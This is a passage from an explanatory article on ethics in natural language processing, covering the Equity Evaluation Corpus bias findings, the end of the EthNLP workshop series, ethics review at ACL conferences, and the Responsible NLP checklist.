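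Kiritchenko and Mohammad called the second set the Equity Evaluation Corpus. It has 8,640 sentences built from 11 templates, such as "The conversation with [person] was [emotional word]". Sixty expressions can fill the [person] slot, including "my sister", "my brother" and 40 first names associated with African American or European American women and men. Seven templates also take one of 20 emotional words. The other four are neutral, such as "I saw [person] in the market".

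If a program gives "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking" a sadness score of 0.72 and "The conversation with my dad was heartbreaking" a score of 0.69 (invented numbers), the difference, Δ, is 0.03. Nobody needs to know the right score for either sentence, because the two only have to be equal. One pair proves little, so Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared 1,584 pairs of scores per program for gender. For race they compared 144 pairs, each consisting of the average score for all the African American names and the average for all the European American names. They then used a t-test to check whether the differences were consistently in one direction, with a strict significance threshold because they ran 438 tests.

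The number of programs that leaned each way was as follows:

| Task | Higher for women | Higher for men | No significant gender difference | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names | No significant race difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 21 | 13 | 12 | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 12 | 23 | 11 | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Joy | 25 | 8 | 12 | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Sadness | 18 | 16 | 12 | 35 | 5 | 6 |
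| Valence | 22 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 29 | 3 |
| Total | 98 | 69 | 52 | 103 | 83 | 33 |

Of the 219 programs, 167 (76%) showed a gender bias and 186 (85%) a race bias. Most programs rated sentences with African American names higher for anger, fear and sadness, and rated the same sentences higher for joy when they had European American names.

The differences were mostly small, averaging no more than 0.03, or 3% of the scale, although the largest for a single pair was 0.34. More programs showed differences for race than for gender, but the race differences were smaller. This can happen because the test detects consistency rather than size, and averaging over many names removes much of the noise that could hide a small bias. A program without a significant bias was therefore not necessarily fair. On the anger task, programs with no significant gender difference had larger gaps between paired sentences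 than the other programs did, but these gaps, about 0.04 in either direction, cancelled out. Most of the programs with no significant difference were also poor at rating tweets.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not establish where the bias came from. Their own simple baseline program learned only from the words in the competition's training tweets, and it too showed small biases, so the tweets must have contributed something. On race, however, its tiny bias ran in the opposite direction to that of most other programs. This suggests that the common pattern came from additional resources, such as word embeddings trained on other text. We can learn more about the role of data from this comparison across systems than from the single "clean" chatbot.

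The templates allow a controlled comparison but make the sentences less realistic. The sentences are short and simple, cover two genders and two racial groups, and change one word at a time, while a real text may mention a person's gender many times. First names can also suggest age or social class. The 2025 survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* describes the corpus as a "stress test rather than a demographic mirror", which seems right. It can be used to detect that a program reacts to a name, but not to measure how often this would matter in use. Kiritchenko and Mohammad also left open whether a consistent difference of 3% would do any harm in practice.

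Kiritchenko and Mohammad published the paper at *SEM, a conference on computational semantics held in New Orleans the same month, so it is not in the workshop's proceedings.

More recent work suggests that this kind of gender bias has become hard to detect in some language models. In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 descriptions of people in photographs, swapped the gender and asked six models which of 26 emotions the person felt. GPT-5 mini showed no significant difference on any emotion, and no model did on more than two. The six models showed four significant differences in total, fewer than the seven or eight expected by chance from about 150 tests at the usual 5% threshold. But Herbert and colleagues compared total counts for men and women rather than matched pairs, so their test could miss the small, consistent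 differences found in 2018. They did not test race. In *No LLM is Free From Bias*, Kumar, Urlana and colleagues (2025) ran the Equity Evaluation Corpus itself, which covers both gender and race, on four small open models, along with five other datasets. Across the six datasets, every model showed some kind of bias.

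## Why no third workshop followed and what took its place

The 2018 workshop in New Orleans was the last in the series. The workshop's pages in the ACL's archive and in dblp, a separate index of computer science publications, list only the 2017 and 2018 editions. The organizers do not seem to have explained publicly why they stopped, and there is no record that anyone planned a third edition or that the ACL turned one down.

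Each edition of a workshop needs a new proposal, so a series can end without anyone deciding to end it. NAACL's *Joint Call for Workshop Proposals* covered the three large conferences of 2019: ACL, NAACL and EMNLP (Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing). Proposals were due on 6 November 2018, five months after the New Orleans workshop, so later events can't explain why there was no third workshop at those conferences.

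### Possible reasons

The most obvious explanation is that the main conferences took over the subject. Santy and colleagues (2021), in *Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature*, credited discussions at workshops and tutorials, including both editions of EthNLP, with several reforms at NLP conferences. Hutchinson (2024), in *Modeling the Sacred*, a paper on NLP's use of religious texts, gives the dates in an appendix:

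| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 2018 | EMNLP accepts submissions on "Ethics and Fairness in NLP" |
| 2019 | NAACL has a special theme, data privacy and model bias |
| 2020 | The ACL conference accepts submissions on "Ethics and NLP"; EMNLP reserves the right to reject papers on ethical grounds |
| 2021 | ACL and NAACL adopt the same policy; all three conferences allow extra space for ethical considerations and give reviewers a set of ethics questions |
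| 2022 | ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service shared by the ACL's conferences, introduces a checklist for responsible research |

Most of these reforms came too late to explain why there was no workshop in 2019. By November 2018 the organizers could see that EMNLP welcomed papers on ethics, but reviewers still had no ethics rules to apply. In *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*, Leins and colleagues (2020) examined a call for papers from before the 2020 policy. Its only provisions on research integrity concerned anonymity, duplicate submission, originality and truthfulness, so a reviewer who thought a paper unethical had no rule to cite. The reforms explain much better why nobody revived the workshop after 2020. By then some of the people behind it were also busy running the new system. Hovy was an ethics chair at EMNLP 2020, NAACL 2022 and ACL 2023, and Bender at NAACL 2021.

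Another possibility is that narrower workshops drew away the papers. ACL's workshops included the *3rd Workshop on Abusive Language Online*, in August 2019, and the *COLING 2020 Third Workshop on NLP for Internet Freedom (NLP4IF)*, which dealt with censorship, disinformation and propaganda. A workshop on gender bias started in 2019, workshops on trustworthy NLP and on NLP for positive impact started in 2021, and all three were still meeting in 2025. Someone with a paper on biased sentiment analysis could now present it to specialists. But the series on abusive language began in 2017, the same year as EthNLP, and the two had coexisted. A proposal like Schmaltz's, about how the whole field should publish, would also have fit poorly at most of these workshops.

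Weak interest may explain why no third workshop followed, since the organizers received fewer submissions in 2018 than in 2017. At least one of them, Hovy, remained involved in workshops and co-edited the proceedings of the third workshop on NLP and computational social science, held in Minneapolis in June 2019 (Volkova, Jurgens, Hovy and colleagues, 2019). One year's drop in submissions is also weak evidence about long-term demand. The French workshop ETeRNAL, for example, met again in 2020 after a gap of five years.

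The most likely explanation is that, after a small second workshop, nobody had both the time and the desire to propose a third by November 2018, and the conferences' own rules later removed much of the reason to try again. This is an inference that any of the four organizers could correct.

### How ethics review worked at NAACL 2021

The ACL adopted a code of ethics in March 2020, taking over the one written by the ACM, a society for computing professionals. EMNLP 2020 was the first of its conferences to apply the code to submissions, and it had to improvise. The organizers called in Hovy and Karën Fort as ethics chairs only after the normal reviewing was over. For NAACL 2021, Fort and Bender began work in September 2020 and finished the following April. NAACL's report on the process describes the following steps:

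1. A month before the deadline, the chairs published advice for authors on new datasets, applications, research on identity characteristics such as gender, and experiments that need a lot of computing power. Authors could add a section on ethical considerations without using up their page limit.
2. The ordinary reviewers flagged papers that raised ethical concerns. They flagged 156 of 1,967 submissions, or 8%.
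3. The two chairs removed flags that reviewers had set by mistake or could not justify. This left 113 papers.
4. Two members of a 38-person ethics committee reviewed each paper. Nobody reviewed work from the country where they were employed, so that a critical review would be less likely to cause them trouble at home.
5. The committee members commented on the research and on how the authors described it. They recommended accepting the paper, accepting it on conditions or rejecting it.
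6. The chairs made recommendations on the 30 papers that still had a good chance of acceptance on scientific grounds. They proposed accepting 11 as they stood, accepting 15 on conditions and rejecting 4. The chairs of each track made the final decisions, and authors had to meet any conditions before submitting the final version.

The committee also reviewed papers that were going to be rejected anyway, which makes sense only because the chairs' main aim was to teach. They thought it pointless to divide papers into ethical and unethical ones and expected a punitive process to do more harm than good. Judged by that aim, the four recommended rejections, 0.2% of all submissions, are not a sign of failure. They also don't show how strict the process was, because the chairs did not know whether some of those papers would have been rejected for other reasons.

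The chairs considered it largely settled that researchers should pay crowdworkers fairly and report how they worked out the rate. There was no such agreement about text copied from websites in bulk. That year, the chairs treated reusing an existing collection differently from creating a new one for distribution. They also warned that some problems come to light too late to fix. For example, a paragraph at the end of a paper can't put right data collection that violated people's privacy.

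Ethics review took a lot of volunteer work. In their own assessment of the process, NAACL's programme chairs suggested that the ACL maintain a permanent review board for authors whose institutions have none. They expected a board to be less of a burden than having volunteers review every flagged paper at every conference.

### Ethics review since 2021

The ACL has since set up a standing ethics committee, which surveyed members' views in early 2022 (Benotti, *Call for Participation in the 2022 ACL Ethics Survey*). The best record of ethics reviews at individual conferences is ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences*, a table that ethics chairs fill in themselves. Several conferences are missing, and the chairs seem to have counted in different ways.

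| Conference | Papers flagged | Ethics reviews | Accepted on conditions | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNLP 2020 | 15 | 15 | 8 | 6 |
| NAACL 2021 | 156 | 113 | 15 | 4 |
| ACL 2021 | 247 | 195 | 28 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2022 | 150 | 44 | 15 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2023 | 83 | 83 | 55 | 2 |
| ACL 2024 | 391 | 56 | 51 | 4 |
| EMNLP 2024 | 369 | 73 | 47 | not given |
| ACL 2025 | 262 | 154 | 36 | 10 |
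| EACL 2026 | 98 | 49 | 0 | 0 |

EMNLP 2021 is left out here because its entry lists more conditional acceptances (145) than reviews (76). The figure of two rejections for EMNLP 2023 is also doubtful, because the chairs added a note that no paper was rejected for ethical reasons in the end.

Ethics review seldom keeps a paper out of a conference and much more often leads to changes in it. The exception is EMNLP 2020, where six of the 15 papers failed, probably because only the most serious cases reached the chairs that year.

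The workload has affected the quality of the advice. At ACL 2021, 110 of the 195 papers had problems that fell into a few common categories, and the chairs sent their authors standard text. Schmaltz had worried in 2018 about boilerplate, but from authors rather than reviewers. On its ethics website, the ACL still says it is "sorely lacking" the people to do all the reviewing it would like.

The ACL can be strict when a violation is easy to establish. In 2026, the ACL conference rejected over 100 already accepted papers because they cited publications that do not exist. Whether a program will harm someone is harder to establish, because experts can't look it up as they can a reference.

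### What the checklist achieved

Schmaltz had wanted authors to write about risks voluntarily, but they now have to answer a question about those risks. As of late 2026, ACL Rolling Review requires every author to complete the checklist and can reject papers for incomplete or misleading answers. It also rejects papers without a limitations section, but an ethics section remains optional.

The checklist dates from NAACL 2022. According to NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research*, its main sources were a checklist from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS and two from NLP papers, one on responsible data use and one on reproducibility. One question is whether the authors discussed any potential risks of their work. ACL Rolling Review's guidance on this question includes all six topics of the 2018 workshop and cites Hovy and Spruit's paper as a source of examples. Authors may answer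 "no" if they explain why, and a "no" is not a reason to reject the paper.

The other half of Schmaltz's proposal, the lay summary, has had less success in NLP. ACL Rolling Review does not require one. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, requested one for each accepted paper in 2025.

Conferences have not always made the completed checklists public, though researchers released a dataset of 1,975 checklist responses from ACL 2023. ACL Rolling Review's policy, set out in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), is to publish the answers alongside accepted papers from that conference onwards. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed all 3,214 checklists from EMNLP's main track and Findings, its second tier of accepted papers. They concluded that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks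 of their work. Authors were much more likely to report technical details, such as how they set up experiments.

The 53% needs some interpretation. In the main track, Jinnath and Zhao counted 223 explanations for a "no" to the question about risks, about 12% of its 1,809 papers. Most of the others presumably answered "not applicable". Though odd for a question meant for every submission, that answer is not always careless, since a new parsing method may have no risks worth discussing. Schmaltz would have exempted such a paper too.

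Jinnath and Zhao also found that 45% of 2,074 explanations for a "no" in the main track were inadequate, which they defined as ten words or fewer. Of these, 213 were blank. Word count is a crude test for the rest, because even ACL Rolling Review's own example of a proper justification, "We were unable to find the license for the dataset we used", is only two words over that limit.

Other results are more damaging. In 281 main-track checklists (15.5%), the answers contradicted each other. Some authors, for example, said they had neither used nor created any data, code or models, then said they had documented them. (The abstract gives 6% for all checklists, which is incompatible with the 15.5% and 18.1% reported for the two tracks.) Some authors who said they had discussed risks referred readers to a limitations section that covered only technical weaknesses, so their "yes" would have misled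 a reviewer who trusted it.

Authors may have a reason to answer "yes" even when it is not true. Jinnath and Zhao cite a 2023 study by Magnusson and colleagues, which examined 10,405 submissions that included an older checklist on reproducibility. Papers with more "yes" answers were accepted more often, though good papers may have had more to report. Some authors gave the same answer to every question.

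The checklist may still have had an effect. Jinnath and Zhao studied one year of accepted papers and had no comparable answers from before the checklist existed, so they couldn't measure a change. Researchers write about ethics more visibly than they used to, and by 2025 another team had collected 1,580 ethics statements from ACL papers. It is unknown whether researchers also do their work differently. Jinnath and Zhao mostly recommend improving the form. They want it to block contradictory answers and empty justifications, and want reviewers to look harder at papers that don't discuss risks.

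### Teaching and new meetings

Two organizers of the Valencia workshop, Bender and Hovy, turned to teaching. In July 2020, they and Xanda Schofield gave a tutorial at the ACL conference for people who wanted to include ethics in their NLP courses. Participants spent an hour on exercises in small groups. In one exercise, students decide what to tell an imaginary LGBTQ classmate who wants to build a program that distinguishes LGBTQ from heterosexual language. The classmate means well and has access to the data, but someone else could use the program to expose people. In the slides, *Integrating Ethics in the NLP curriculum* (Bender, Hovy and Schofield, 2020), they advised teachers to have students ask questions "rather than treat ethics as a checklist", although the ACL itself had a checklist within two years.

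*Practising responsibility* (Nissim, Patti and Savoldi, 2025) describes a full course in NLP ethics that started at the University of Groningen in 2021/22 and has also run in Pavia and Turin. Over six weeks, students cover topics such as bias, dual use and data ownership. In one assignment they check the ethics statements of published papers against the ACL's list. The first group interviewed senior researchers, most of them members of the ACL's ethics committee, and later groups explained language technology to secondary-school pupils. The course's designers wrote the report, so it is better evidence that such teaching is feasible than that it changes how graduates work.

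Some people also still seem to want a general meeting. *Ethical LLMs 2025*, at the Recent Advances in NLP conference (RANLP), was announced in its call as the first workshop on ethical concerns in training, evaluating and deploying large language models. Its topics ranged from bias and transparency to the use of chatbots in mental health care. Limiting the workshop to large language models excluded much less of NLP than it would have in 2018. All three organizers came from Lancaster University, and none had organized EthNLP.

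Fort, who co-organized ETeRNAL in 2015, is one of three guest editors of a special issue on the ethics of NLP in Computational Linguistics, the field's oldest journal. The journal invited work on subjects including conflicts of interest, the people who label data, environmental damage and the results of a decade of research on bias (Computational Linguistics, 2026). It particularly encouraged interdisciplinary work. Submissions closed on 27 November 2026, and the journal expects to publish the issue in October 2027.
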